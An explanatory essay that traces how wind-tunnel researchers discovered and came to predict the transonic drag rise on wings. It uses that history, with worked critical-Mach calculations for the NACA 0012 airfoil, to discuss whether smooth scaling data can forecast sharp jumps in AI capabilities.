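# The sudden drag rise near the speed of sound and the forecasting of sharp transitions in AI

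## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A wing's drag coefficient measures how much air resistance its shape produces after adjusting for speed, air density and wing size. It stays nearly constant over most of the speeds at which propeller aircraft fly, then rises steeply close to the speed of sound. The phrase "sound barrier" comes from a graph of this rise. Air & Space's *Mach 1* recounts that the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton showed one to a reporter in 1935 and compared the climbing curve to a barrier. Wind tunnel tests had found the effect in 1918, long before anyone could explain it.

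Some measurements of artificial intelligence show a similar pattern. Language models are programs that learn to predict text. Researchers can give the same test to a series of models that differ mainly in size. On some tests, the small models and models ten times larger both score near zero, and scores climb only at still larger sizes. Researchers call an ability that follows this pattern emergent.

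The question is whether smooth earlier data can warn of a sharp turn in what AI systems are able to do, and whether it can warn of one in a risk metric, meaning a measured rate or score for dangerous ability or unwanted behaviour. The wing is a useful comparison because engineers now know where the smooth part of its drag curve ends, why it ends there, and how much of this anyone could have worked out beforehand. All of this is still unsettled for AI. The curves for drag and AI may look alike, but they need not have the same cause.

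### Measuring a wing

The Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the same air. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* gives the speed of sound in standard air at sea level as about 1,117 feet per second. That is roughly 760 miles per hour, so an aircraft flying at 380 miles per hour there is at Mach 0.5. Sound travels more slowly in cold air. When the Bell X-1 became the first aircraft to fly faster than sound, in 1947, it reached Mach 1.06 at only 700 miles per hour because the air was colder at its altitude of 43,000 feet.

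The drag coefficient, as NASA's *Drag Coefficient* defines it, is

C = D / (½ρV²A)

where D is the drag force, ρ the density of the air, V the speed and A a reference area, here the area of the wing. Turned round, the formula gives the drag: D = C × ½ρV²A. If C stays constant, doubling the speed quadruples the drag. The flat part of the graph is just this square rule holding good, and the steep part is drag over and above the rule.

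Vidal, Catlin and Chudyk (1973) tested a symmetrical airfoil common in helicopter rotors, the NACA 0012, at ten Mach numbers from 0.40 to 0.95 in *Two-Dimensional Subsonic Experiments with an NACA 0012 Airfoil*. With the airfoil pointing straight into the airflow, its drag coefficient grew by about 14 percent between Mach 0.40 and 0.725, then rose markedly above Mach 0.75. On some shapes, the coefficient exceeds ten times its low-speed value before it peaks near Mach 1.

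The critical Mach number and the drag-divergence Mach number are easy to confuse. The critical Mach number is the flight Mach number at which air somewhere on the wing first reaches the speed of sound. The aircraft itself is still flying slower than sound, because air speeds up as it passes over the wing. The drag-divergence Mach number is slightly higher, and is where the drag coefficient starts to climb steeply. Some of the confusion is historical. The experimenters of 1918 wrote of a "critical speed", but Anderson points out that their measurements had already passed drag divergence. For the NACA 0012 airfoil, theory gives a critical Mach number of 0.725, though pressure measurements by Vidal and colleagues suggested that the true figure is a little higher.

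Extrapolation means extending a curve fitted to past data beyond the range of those data. Extending a straight line through the growth between Mach 0.40 and 0.725 to Mach 0.85 gives a drag coefficient about 19 percent above its starting level. The real coefficient rises above that line soon after Mach 0.75. NASA warns against the cruder mistake of measuring a coefficient at 200 miles per hour and applying it at Mach 2, about 1,400 miles per hour. The square rule alone gives 49 times the drag at seven times the speed. At Mach 2, shock waves, which are very thin sheets across which air pressure rises abruptly, add a kind of drag that is absent at 200 miles per hour.

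### Measuring a language model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Pretraining loss is the average of this value over all tokens. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a twentieth has a loss of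 3.0. A perfect predictor would score zero. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the figures for his company's models and argued that developers should adopt pretraining loss as a common measure.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The simplest is a power law:

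L = aC⁻ᵇ

Here L is the loss, C now stands for training computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this relationship is a straight line, which makes it very tempting to extend.

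The square rule for drag is also a power law, with an exponent of 2. It fits very well at low speed and fails near the speed of sound. So a power law that fits well over a long range may still fail just beyond it, though the good fit is not evidence that it will.

People who worry about AI, or want to use it, mostly look at benchmark scores rather than loss. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Scores have a floor and a ceiling, so two models of quite different ability can both score at the floor if the questions are hard enough. Models with similar loss can also have different scores. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. Lorica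 (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports overall capability scores of 127 and 149 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, so even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed the gain.

### Corners, jumps and thresholds

A corner is a place where a curve's slope changes sharply while its level stays continuous. The drag curve has a corner. Just past it, drag is only a little higher than just before it but is growing much faster. A jump is a large change in the level itself over a small change in the quantity on the horizontal axis. Air pressure along the surface of the same wing jumps at the shock wave. The shock is far thinner than a sheet of paper, so a graph of the pressure has a near-vertical step there. When Vidal and colleagues tilted their wing section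 by one degree, the step was just over a quarter of the way back from the front edge at Mach 0.75 and just over halfway back at Mach 0.80. Corners and jumps are both sharp transitions, but a corner leaves more time to react because the level stays close to its old value for a stretch afterward.

It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened from only a few data points. The 1973 tests had no setting between Mach 0.75 and 0.80, so those drag readings alone can't rule out a jump in that gap. Graphs of AI progress often have much wider gaps, since each point may represent a model several times larger than the one before.

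In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to the OpenAI losses that Pachocki published, ordered by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, seven times as fast. The fit therefore has a corner, but two lines hinged at a breakpoint will produce a corner from almost any data, so the fit alone cannot exclude a jump. The terms are also used loosely. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, uses both "jump" and "kink" for this same feature.

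Crossing a threshold is also different, because someone chooses the threshold. Aircraft designers need a single figure for the start of the drag rise. In *Configuration Aerodynamics*, Mason (2006) uses the Mach number at which the slope of the drag coefficient against Mach number reaches 0.10, but notes that several other definitions exist. For a wing with a drag coefficient of 0.010, that slope means about 10% more drag for each increase of 0.01 in Mach number. A designer who chose a slope of 0.05 would get a lower Mach number from the same measurements. Different definitions may partly explain why Blackwell, of NASA's Langley Research Center, puts the abrupt drag rise of the NACA 0012 airfoil at about Mach 0.70, while the 1973 tests put it above 0.75. Differences between the wind tunnels could account for the rest of the gap.

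A smooth curve can have abrupt consequences when it crosses a threshold. Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki that AI developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and stop at each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached some milestone. A company's work would change a great deal on the day it reached such a limit, even if its loss curve showed no bend.

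### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of AI ability use three different horizontal axes, and a forecast made on one of them does not carry over to the others.

On a graph against model scale, each point is a separate finished model, and the scale axis shows its size, the amount of text it learned from, or the computation used to train it. Scaling laws describe curves on this kind of graph. A forecast made from one has the form "a model with ten times the computation will score 60 percent", with no date attached. To add a date, a forecaster also has to predict when somebody will pay for that model and assume that the training method stays the same until then.

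A graph of steps within one training run follows a single model of fixed size as it learns. If an ability appears abruptly at step 40,000, the change is real for that model, but it doesn't show whether a model half the size would ever acquire the ability, let alone the year the public will first encounter it.

When scores are plotted over calendar time, each point is usually a model at its release date, so the curve reflects everything developers changed between releases. If scores on a test rise five points with every doubling of computation, a company that releases models of one size for two years and then one with sixteen times the computation will produce a twenty-point jump over calendar time. The same scores rise steadily when plotted against computation.

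Something like this may explain the corner of February 2026. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. gw offers this as the explanation that others must improve on, not as established fact, and it fits what was publicly known about the company. However, OpenAI's chart is plotted against dates, and Raschka wished for the same plot against training computation. That plot would largely settle whether the models became better for a given amount of computation or simply received more of it.

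Wind tunnel tests of a wing don't have this problem. *A critical assessment of wind tunnel results for the NACA 0012 airfoil* compares results from more than 40 wind tunnels. No single experiment gave a complete set of reliable data, but together they establish the airfoil's properties with reasonable confidence. The years 2022 to 2026 can't be repeated in this way. The aeronautical counterpart of an AI progress chart would be a chart of the fastest flight by year, which rose from 401.5 miles per hour in 1931 to 700 in 1947. Those speeds depended on engines, budgets and a war as well as aerodynamics. Designers also learned to delay the drag rise. Blackwell found that on a newer "supercritical" airfoil, shaped for that purpose, it didn't begin until just above Mach 0.82.

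Forecasters can at least test an extrapolation over calendar time against the past. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to historical data and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which steepens without limit as it nears a fixed date. This is a fair way to choose between curves, but the chosen curve can still miss a kind of turn that the historical data do not contain.

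### What it would mean to anticipate a transition

"Could anyone have seen it coming?" bundles together four questions, and a forecaster can do well on one and badly on the next.

Forecasting a sharp transition involves four questions. The first is whether the transition will come at all. The second is where it will come, whether that is a Mach number, a model size or a date. A forecaster might correctly expect drag to climb before Mach 1 but place the climb at 0.90 on a wing where it starts at 0.75. The third is how large the transition will be. An engine that can push an aircraft through a doubling or tripling of the drag coefficient, which is about what modern designs face, may be too weak for a tenfold rise. The fourth is the lead time, or how far ahead of the transition the warning arrives. On the NACA 0012 airfoil, the theoretical critical Mach number is about 0.025 below the point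 where drag starts to climb, a gap of about 19 miles per hour at sea level. For AI, the lead time might be measured in months or in doublings of computation, and whether it is enough depends on how long the response takes.

Researchers who study sharp transitions in AI hold three main views on how well these transitions can be forecast. The first is that most jumps result from how tests are scored, and that the underlying quantity changes smoothly and predictably. The second is that some jumps are real changes in what a model can do, and that the curve before them doesn't show where they will occur. The third is that a real jump can still be forecast if someone finds and measures a precursor, a quantity that changes before the transition and is tied to its cause.

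## How wind tunnels found the drag rise, 1918 to 1935

### What ballistics had already shown

Bullets and shells flew faster than sound long before aircraft did, and the earliest evidence of a drag rise comes from them. In the 1740s the British scientist Benjamin Robins invented the ballistic pendulum, a heavy hanging block that swings when a projectile hits it. The size of the swing gives the projectile's speed on arrival, so shots from different distances show how much the air slowed them. *The High-Speed Frontier* (Becker, 1980) credits Robins with discovering the effect. Robins found that at lower speeds air resistance grew with the square of the speed, which amounts to a constant drag coefficient. At higher speeds it grew more like the cube, so doubling the speed multiplied the resistance by about eight instead of four. He noticed that the change came at nearly the speed of sound. He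 guessed that a vacuum formed behind the projectile, and he left the details of the change to later experimenters.

Nineteenth-century physicists then worked out much of the theory of shock waves, as Anderson recounts. Bernhard Riemann tried to calculate how air changes across a shock in 1858 but got it wrong because he treated the process as reversible. William Rankine, an engineering professor in Glasgow, derived the correct equations twelve years later. The French ballistician Pierre Hugoniot derived them independently in 1887. That same year, Ernst Mach showed the Academy of Sciences in Vienna a photograph of the shock waves around a bullet in flight. By 1908, Ludwig Prandtl and his student Theodor Meyer had extended the equations to shocks at an angle to the flow.

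John Stack, the engineer who led much of the American research from the late 1920s, wrote in a later review that a century of ballistics had been of practically no use to aeronautics. Ballisticians had mostly studied projectiles moving faster than sound, with a fairly steady supersonic flow around them. Around a wing moving just below the speed of sound, some of the air is slower than sound and some is faster, and the flow is likely to be unsteady. Robins's result also suggested that something would happen near the speed of sound, but on some wings the trouble starts at less than half that speed.

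### The first high-speed tunnel

In aviation, the problem first appeared at propeller tips. Aeroplanes of the First World War flew at less than 125 miles per hour, but some of their propeller tips passed the speed of sound because a tip circles the shaft as it moves forward with the aircraft. Sylvanus Reed, an American who had invented a thin metal propeller, wrote of a general "tradition" in the profession that propellers had a critical point near that speed. According to Becker, the only evidence Reed could find for the tradition was a British test by E. J. H. Lynam. Lynam had spun a wooden model propeller up to a tip speed of 1,180 feet per second, the fastest its walnut blades could stand. The propeller lost thrust and gained drag, but the test produced no figures that a designer could use.

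In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, of the US Army's propeller branch at McCook Field in Ohio, instead held a short piece of propeller blade still and blew air past it. No existing wind tunnel was fast enough, so they built one that could reach speeds from 25 to 465 miles per hour. It was nearly nineteen feet long and fourteen inches across where the model sat. They tested six airfoils, or wing cross-sections, with a chord (the distance from front edge to back edge) of one inch. The airfoils ranged in thickness from 8 to 20 percent of the chord.

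At high speed, the lift coefficient (lift adjusted for speed, density and area, as with drag) fell sharply and the drag coefficient rose. Caldwell and Fales called the speed at which this happened the "critical speed". In their lift curve for an airfoil at eight degrees to the oncoming air, which Anderson reproduces, the sharp drop begins at 350 miles per hour, or about Mach 0.46 in standard air at sea level. They also found that thin sections had higher critical speeds than thick ones, which propeller designers could use without knowing the cause. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, published the results in 1920.

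Caldwell and Fales made an error in calculating their lift and drag coefficients. To convert a measured force into a coefficient, they had to account for the density of the air, which changes in the tunnel at high speed. Bernoulli's equation relates pressure to speed, and they used a form of it that holds only when density is constant, so their coefficients came out about ten percent too low at the higher speeds. The drag rise was still visible in their results. An error of this kind grows gradually with speed, so it can't produce a sudden break, and it made the rise look smaller than it was.

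Sources also disagree about whether the 1918 tests measured drag. Anderson quotes the original report as describing an increased drag coefficient, and Becker says the tests showed drag increases on the thicker sections and at large angles. But the physicists who took over the work a few years later wrote that nobody at McCook Field had obtained drag measurements. The original report is better evidence than their later denial, but the later experiments are firmer evidence for the drag rise. The 1918 tests are strongest on the loss of lift.

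Caldwell and Fales did not explain the break, and Becker notes that they never mentioned the speed of sound. They included a theory by George de Bothezat, an aerodynamicist whom NACA had lent to McCook Field. He proposed that moving air could bear only a limited shear stress, the drag of one layer sliding past the next, and that beyond this limit the flow would tear away from the wing. The experimenters had some reason to find this plausible, because Orville Wright had told them that he had seen the air in his own slow wind tunnel follow either of two patterns under identical conditions. A change of pattern at high speed therefore did not surprise them.

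De Bothezat was right that the flow came away from the wing, but his theory left out the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound, which is needed to apply the result elsewhere. A critical speed of 350 miles per hour holds only for air at the tunnel's temperature. At 43,000 feet, where sound travels at about 660 miles per hour, the same section at the same angle would reach its critical Mach number of 0.46 at roughly 300 miles per hour, about 50 below what a designer relying on the tunnel speed would have expected.

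British engineers went on testing whole propellers. In 1923 G. P. Douglas and R. McK. Wood ran a wooden one, with a tip section 10 percent thick, in a low-speed tunnel. Losses began at about 0.78 times the speed of sound. By 1.08 times, the propeller's efficiency, the share of engine power that it turns into useful thrust, had dropped from 0.67 to 0.36. Reed, by contrast, ran metal propellers with tips only about 4 percent thick at up to nearly one and a half times the speed of sound. He found no significant change near the speed of sound and only a small loss above it. His report had a cumbersome title and little data, which Becker suspects is why later researchers seldom cited it. But it showed that the "tradition" was wrong in one respect, because a sufficiently thin blade could largely avoid the losses.

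### Forces, pressures and oil

The next American experiments took place at a General Electric factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, where a 5,000-horsepower compressor could supply a jet of air about a foot wide at close to the speed of sound. Briggs, Hull and Dryden (1925) explain in *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils at High Speeds* that running the compressor for science alone cost too much, so they took many of their measurements during the factory's own commercial tests of the machine. The air speed often changed before they had finished a set of readings, and the noise made it hard for the observers to talk to one another. Becker adds that they worked on Christmas Day 1923, and that Hugh Dryden and Lyman Briggs once walked through the town shouting at each other, not realising that the jet had temporarily deafened them.

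Briggs and colleagues tested six steel propeller sections, from 10 to 20 percent thick, at 550 to 1,000 feet per second. This time they plotted the coefficients against the ratio of air speed to the speed of sound, which they noted makes any departure from the square law easy to see. On the thickest section, at angles near zero, the lift coefficient stayed level up to a ratio of about 0.65 and then fell very rapidly. It stayed level to higher ratios on thinner sections. The drag coefficient generally rose slowly with speed, but on the thicker sections at moderate angles it began to rise much faster at about the ratio where lift began to fall. The researchers called this point the "critical value" but added that it was "not sharply defined". The drag curve bent gradually, so two people reading the same graph could have placed the point differently.

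They also cautioned that the meaning of the changes was not entirely clear, but supposed that drag would increase as soon as the air anywhere on the wing reached the speed of sound. Experimenters already knew from low-speed tests that air near the surface moves much faster than the wing itself, and that the difference is usually greater for thick sections and large angles. The hypothesis therefore fitted the order in which the sections had failed. Becker regards it as the first hypothesis that has held up. It also implied that low-speed measurements of how much the air speeds up over a wing should help to predict when the drag rise will start, but nobody followed this up for about ten years.

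Briggs and Dryden then measured pressures instead of forces. The Lynn compressor was no longer available, so they built a smaller apparatus at the Army's Edgewood Arsenal, with a jet only two inches across. Their models were so small that each had room for at most two pressure holes, so they made seven copies with the holes in different places, which gave them thirteen positions in all. Their results, which NACA published in 1926, covered Mach 0.5 to 1.08. Beyond the critical speed, the pressure on the upper surface jumped suddenly between a third and a half of the way back from the front edge, then stayed nearly level almost to the rear.

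Stalled wings were known to produce a level stretch of that kind. When a wing tilts too steeply at low speed, the air stops following its upper surface and leaves a region of slow, churning air behind. This is called separation, and it destroys lift and adds drag. Briggs and Dryden concluded that the same thing was happening at high speed, even when the wing was not tilted. To check, they painted the models with coloured oil and put them in the jet. A line formed in the oil where the flow had left the surface, which confirmed the separation but did not explain its cause.

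Becker later found part of the answer in Briggs and Dryden's own pressure data, which show quite clearly that air over the wing was moving faster than sound ahead of the places where shock waves probably stood. Briggs and Dryden believed that pressure in a moving airstream could not fall much below the value at which the air reaches the speed of sound, so they attributed any lower reading to dead air. Becker thinks they may have made this mistake because their pressure holes on the rear part of the wing's upper surface were a quarter of a chord apart, too far to show exactly where the pressure rose. In the same series of tests, they recognised a shock wave in front of the wing at Mach 1.08, when the whole airstream was faster than sound, but they did not suspect one when the airstream was slower than sound.

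In 1929 they published measurements on 24 airfoils from the British and American families that the Army and Navy used for propellers. By then the problem had become less urgent. Designers could give propellers thin metal tips or gear them to turn more slowly than the engine, and either measure kept the losses small at the speeds aircraft then flew. Stack recalled that engineers had not been seriously concerned, since they could generally design for low tip speeds. They could work around the drag rise before they could explain it, but only on propellers.

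### Stack's tunnel and the compressibility burble

Stack joined NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia in 1928 and worked on its new high-speed tunnel. The laboratory already had a large tunnel inside a pressurised tank, and the compressed air released from the tank between tests could run the high-speed tunnel for about a minute at a time. In the first version, the air crossed an open gap, and the tunnel shook so violently that the engineers soon enclosed the gap. Their pressure measurements from the enclosed tunnel resembled Briggs and Dryden's but differed in detail, and they had no way to tell which set was right.

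Late in 1929 the British theorist G. I. Taylor visited Langley, and his work on slower flows seemed to cast doubt on the tunnel's figures. Stack and his section head, Eastman Jacobs, put the data aside and never published them, and someone later threw them out. Becker reports that the measurements are now thought to have been valid at all but the highest speeds. A research group working at new speeds, with no reliable earlier results for comparison, can easily discard a correct reading because it looks wrong. Stack eventually tested the tunnel indirectly. He used its airfoil measurements to calculate how a full-size propeller should behave, and compared the answer with tests of a real one in another tunnel. The two agreed fairly well, although the calculated losses began at a somewhat lower speed.

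Stack (1933), in *The N.A.C.A. High-Speed Wind Tunnel*, published the first results from the enclosed tunnel, which was now eleven inches across. The paper covered airfoils 6, 8 and 10 percent thick at angles up to twelve degrees. As the speed increased, the lift and drag coefficients grew slightly until the flow broke down. Lift then fell markedly and drag climbed fast. As earlier experimenters had found, the breakdown came at lower speeds on thicker sections and at larger angles. Stack called the breakdown the "compressibility burble". Compressibility is the tendency of air to change density under pressure, which matters little at low speed. "Burble" already meant the loss of lift in a stall, and Caldwell and Fales had used it for the high-speed effect before Stack did.

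By this time the problem extended beyond propellers. Stack wrote in his introduction that racing aircraft had reached half the speed of sound, which Anderson takes as a reference to the British seaplane that set the 1931 speed record. A designer can slow a propeller tip by changing the gearing, but a wing has to travel as fast as the aircraft.

### The shock wave made visible

Light bends slightly as it passes through air of varying density. A schlieren system uses lenses to turn this bending into bright and dark patches, so that changes in density show up in a photograph. Jacobs, an amateur astronomer, knew a closely related test for telescope mirrors and is thought to have suggested the method to Stack. Langley's library had only a schematic drawing of such a system. The engineers built one from it, with lenses of about the quality of a reading glass, an electric spark as the light source,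 and celluloid windows in the tunnel walls.

Their first subject was a cylinder about half an inch thick. The pictures showed that shock waves formed and the flow separated from the cylinder with the airstream at only 0.6 times the speed of sound. People came from all over the laboratory to look. Theodore Theodorsen, Langley's leading theorist, said the apparent shock waves had to be an "optical illusion" because the airstream was slower than sound. Becker writes that Theodorsen's colleagues never let him forget the remark. Stack repeated it at the 1936 staff dinner, where he played Theodorsen in a skit and imitated his Norwegian accent.

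Theodorsen's mistake was to rely on the speed of the air approaching the cylinder, when the speed beside the surface was what mattered. The approaching air was subsonic, as he said, but it sped up as it went around the cylinder. Briggs and colleagues had published that point about nine years earlier.

In 1934 Stack and Jacobs photographed the flow over a NACA 0012 airfoil, the same section that Vidal and colleagues tested in 1973, and found a shock wave on its upper surface. In Anderson's account of what the pictures revealed, air accelerates over the top of the wing and, once the wing is flying fast enough, some of it passes the speed of sound and forms a supersonic pocket. The pocket ends at a shock wave that stands almost upright on the surface, where the pressure rises abruptly. The boundary layer, a thin layer of air next to the surface that friction has slowed, has too little momentum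 to keep moving against this rise in pressure, so it separates from the wing. A broad region of separated air then trails behind the shock, and the wing gains drag and loses lift.

A shock wave caused the separation that Briggs and Dryden had traced in oil. At low speed, none of the air flowing over a wing is supersonic, so no shock forms. This is why the drag curve can stay almost level over a wide range of speeds and then turn upward.

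Jacobs announced the discovery in Rome in the autumn of 1935, at the fifth Volta conference, an invitation-only meeting on high speeds in aviation. He showed some of the Langley photographs and derived a relation between the strongest suction on a wing at low speed and the wing's critical Mach number. This made the idea of 1925 usable, because an engineer could now estimate the critical Mach number of a new shape without a high-speed test.

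In 1938 Stack, W. F. Lindsey and Robert Littell published fuller evidence in *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*. They combined photographs with pressure readings taken at the same moment from 54 points on a single airfoil, whereas the earlier readings came from thirteen points spread over seven models. They identified the shock on the airfoil as the source of the extra drag, but warned that a complete understanding would need considerably more experiments.

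The theory available in 1908 could not fully explain the drag rise. The equations of Rankine and Hugoniot give the state of the air behind a shock when the state in front of it is known, but they don't show whether a wing flying slower than sound will have a shock, or where on the wing it would stand. In 1925 Briggs and his colleagues tied the drag rise to air reaching the speed of sound somewhere on the surface, and in 1926 Briggs and Dryden demonstrated separation. They did not yet know that a shock links the two. Air speeds up past the speed of sound over the wing, then slows abruptly at the shock, which makes the boundary layer separate. Better theory might have revealed this, but the discovery came from photographs.

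### Extending the low-speed curves

Suppose an engineer in 1933 had only the low-speed half of Stack's graphs and extended the curves. The drag coefficient had been growing slightly, so the engineer would have forecast more slight growth. The lift forecast would have been wrong in direction as well as size. Anderson quotes Stack's description of the lift coefficient as rising slowly at first, then faster above half the speed of sound, and finally dropping as the flow broke down. An engineer who allowed for the faster rise just before the drop would have forecast an even higher lift coefficient and missed by more.

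Theory would have encouraged the same mistake. The Prandtl–Glauert rule, a 1920s correction for compressibility, predicts growing lift, and Stack found that it agreed with his measurements at speeds below the burble. That agreement was a good reason to trust the rule at the speeds he had tested, but it didn't show where the rule would stop working.

On some wings, drag did increase before the critical speed. Stack's later review reported that drag on thin, efficient sections usually varied very little until the critical speed and then rose abruptly, while drag on thick sections could increase considerably earlier. He thought this was because air over the rear of a wing moves into rising pressure. The pressure rise gets steeper as the Mach number goes up, and it is steeper to begin with on a thick section, so the flow there tends to separate sooner. He added that nobody clearly understood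 the problem. If he was right, the early increase came from a milder form of the same trouble, separation without a shock. An engineer might have taken it as a warning, but could not have used it to find the speed at which the steep climb begins, and it was faintest on the thin sections that designers most wanted to use at high speed.

The low-speed end of the curve was unreliable too. In the Caldwell and Fales graph, the lift coefficient also climbs at the very lowest speeds, and they did not explain why. Anderson guesses that this was related to their tiny one-inch models and not to the speed of sound. If so, anyone who fitted a line through all the early points would have included an effect of the apparatus in the forecast.

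The useful warning in the 1918 data came from comparing airfoils. Thick sections at large angles showed the break within the tunnel's speed range, but at small angles, as Briggs and colleagues remarked, the tunnel was too slow to reach it. A thin section at a small angle therefore gave only a smooth curve. Across the whole set, though, the break moved to higher speeds as the sections got thinner, so a reader could reasonably expect the thin ones to break as well, somewhere beyond 465 miles per hour. This inference was possible only because some airfoils had already shown the break in the tunnel, and finding where the others would break still required a faster airstream.

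## What theory could calculate in advance and what it could not

The slight early growth in a wing's drag does not show where the steep climb will begin. Stack put the start of the early growth on the NACA 0012 airfoil at about Mach 0.21, less than a third of its critical Mach number.

Pressure readings from the same wing at the same low speeds are far more useful. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing and its pressure falls, so an engineer can use the pressure drop to calculate how much the air has sped up. The engineer can then estimate the flight speed at which the fastest air will reach the speed of sound.

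### From suction to the speed of sound

Engineers express the pressure at a point on a wing as a pressure coefficient:

Cp = (p − p∞) / (½ρV²)

Here p is the pressure at that point and p∞ is the pressure of the undisturbed air. The denominator also appears in the drag coefficient. A negative Cp means suction. At low speed, Cp equals 1 − (u/V)², where u is the speed of the air at that point. When the NACA 0012 points straight into the airflow, its lowest Cp is about −0.43, so u is about 20 percent greater than V there.

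The air over the wing reaches the speed of sound before the wing itself reaches 1/1.2 of that speed, or about Mach 0.84. This is because air cools as it speeds up, which lowers the speed of sound over the wing, and because the suction gets stronger as the wing flies faster.

The Prandtl–Glauert rule estimates how much stronger:

Cp = Cp0 / √(1 − M²)

Cp0 is the low-speed value and M is the flight Mach number. The rule multiplies the suction by 1.15 at Mach 0.5, by 1.40 at Mach 0.7 and by 1.67 at Mach 0.8. According to Anderson, Herman Glauert published a rigorous derivation in Britain in 1927, and Prandtl had worked out the same rule in Germany a few years earlier without publishing it. The rule comes from an equation for smooth, frictionless flow in which changes of speed along the direction of flight are multiplied by (1 − M²). At low speed this multiplier is almost 1 and has almost no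 effect. As M approaches 1, the multiplier shrinks, and the changes of speed have to grow for the equation to balance.

Prandtl and Glauert got such a simple equation by assuming that the wing disturbs the air only slightly. Stack explained that this amounts to using one speed of sound for the whole flow, and so ignoring the extra speed that air picks up over the wing. The rule therefore underestimates how much the suction grows. The error is small on thin wings and larger on thick wings or wings producing a lot of lift.

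The engineer also needs to know how much suction corresponds to air moving at exactly the speed of sound. If friction and heat transfer are negligible, the flight Mach number alone determines the pressure at which this happens, as a fraction of the surrounding pressure:

p*/p∞ = [(2 + (γ − 1)M²) / (γ + 1)]^(γ/(γ−1))

The constant γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. At a flight Mach number of 0.74 the fraction is 0.76, so air anywhere on the wing is moving at the speed of sound once its pressure has dropped by 24 percent. Converting this into a pressure coefficient gives

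Cp,cr = (2/(γM²)) × {[(2 + (γ − 1)M²) / (γ + 1)]^(γ/(γ−1)) − 1}

which engineers call the critical pressure coefficient. No property of the wing appears in it. San Diego State University's *The Sonic Creep*, a teaching exercise, has students raise the flight speed and watch this curve and the Prandtl–Glauert curve approach each other. The wing's suction grows with speed while the suction needed for sonic flow shrinks, and the critical Mach number is where they meet.

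### The NACA 0012 worked through

With Cp0 at −0.43, the two formulas give these values:

| Flight Mach number | Strongest suction on the wing (Cp) | Suction needed for sonic flow (Cp,cr) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.13 |
| 0.60 | −0.54 | −1.29 |
| 0.70 | −0.60 | −0.78 |
| 0.737 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 0.80 | −0.72 | −0.43 |

The curves cross at about Mach 0.737, or roughly 560 miles per hour at sea level, which is close to the theoretical value of 0.725 that Vidal and colleagues gave for the same airfoil. Without the Prandtl–Glauert rule, the suction would stay at −0.43 and the curves would cross at Mach 0.80. A small error in the starting measurement would matter much less. If the low-speed suction were really −0.45, the curves would cross at Mach 0.73.

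The same arithmetic explains why thick sections and large angles of attack gave trouble first in the early wind tunnels. A section thin enough to have a low-speed suction of only −0.20 has a critical Mach number of about 0.83, compared with about 0.61 for a section tilted until its suction is −1.0.

The suction in the middle column keeps growing with no bend at Mach 0.737, so an engineer who plotted it alone would see no more warning in it than in the drag curve. The warning comes from the other column, which is derived from the physics of air and which nobody could have obtained by fitting a curve to the wing's past behaviour.

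Aerodynamicists have published different versions of that second curve. Kirkman (2016), in *Transonic Flow Around Swept Wings*, compared several well-known ones and found that, at the speeds where real wings run into trouble, their values for the critical Mach number can differ by as much as 0.03. A wing designed for a critical Mach number of 0.66 might have one of 0.63. Theodore von Kármán, a former student of Prandtl's, credited the formula above to Eastman Jacobs. A simpler version by Hermann Schlichting would put the NACA 0012 at 0.75 instead of 0.737. All the versions show the same trend, and the choice hardly matters for a rough warning, but 0.03 is about 23 miles per hour at sea level, enough for an aircraft to miss its promised speed.

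### Who made the calculation first

Becker regards Jacobs's 1935 Volta paper as the first derivation, and places it in the printed version that NACA issued in March 1936. Stack published a note in October 1935 that covered some of the same material, and his fuller 1938 report credited Jacobs with the derivation. Kirkman, however, could not find it in any of Jacobs's papers.

In a confidential 1940 NACA report, Russell Robinson and Ray Wright turned the method, which others had originated, into a working handbook. They applied it to many specific shapes and to combinations of shapes that disturb each other's airflow. Stack thought the report extremely useful to designers.

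Somebody could have combined the necessary ideas before 1930. Dryden knew the equations for pressure and speed in compressible air from his doctoral studies, which he finished in 1919, Briggs and his colleagues had suggested by 1925 that local sonic flow caused the trouble, and Glauert's rule was in print by 1927. One obstacle was that few people knew the theory. W. F. Lindsey, who joined the Langley group in 1931, recalled that practically everything the group knew about compressible flow came from five or six pages of a textbook by Glauert. The other obstacle was that local sonic flow was still one of several hypotheses. Becker thinks the photographs and pressure readings of 1934 gave the old idea real meaning, whether or not Stack and Jacobs had first read about it in Briggs and Dryden's reports.

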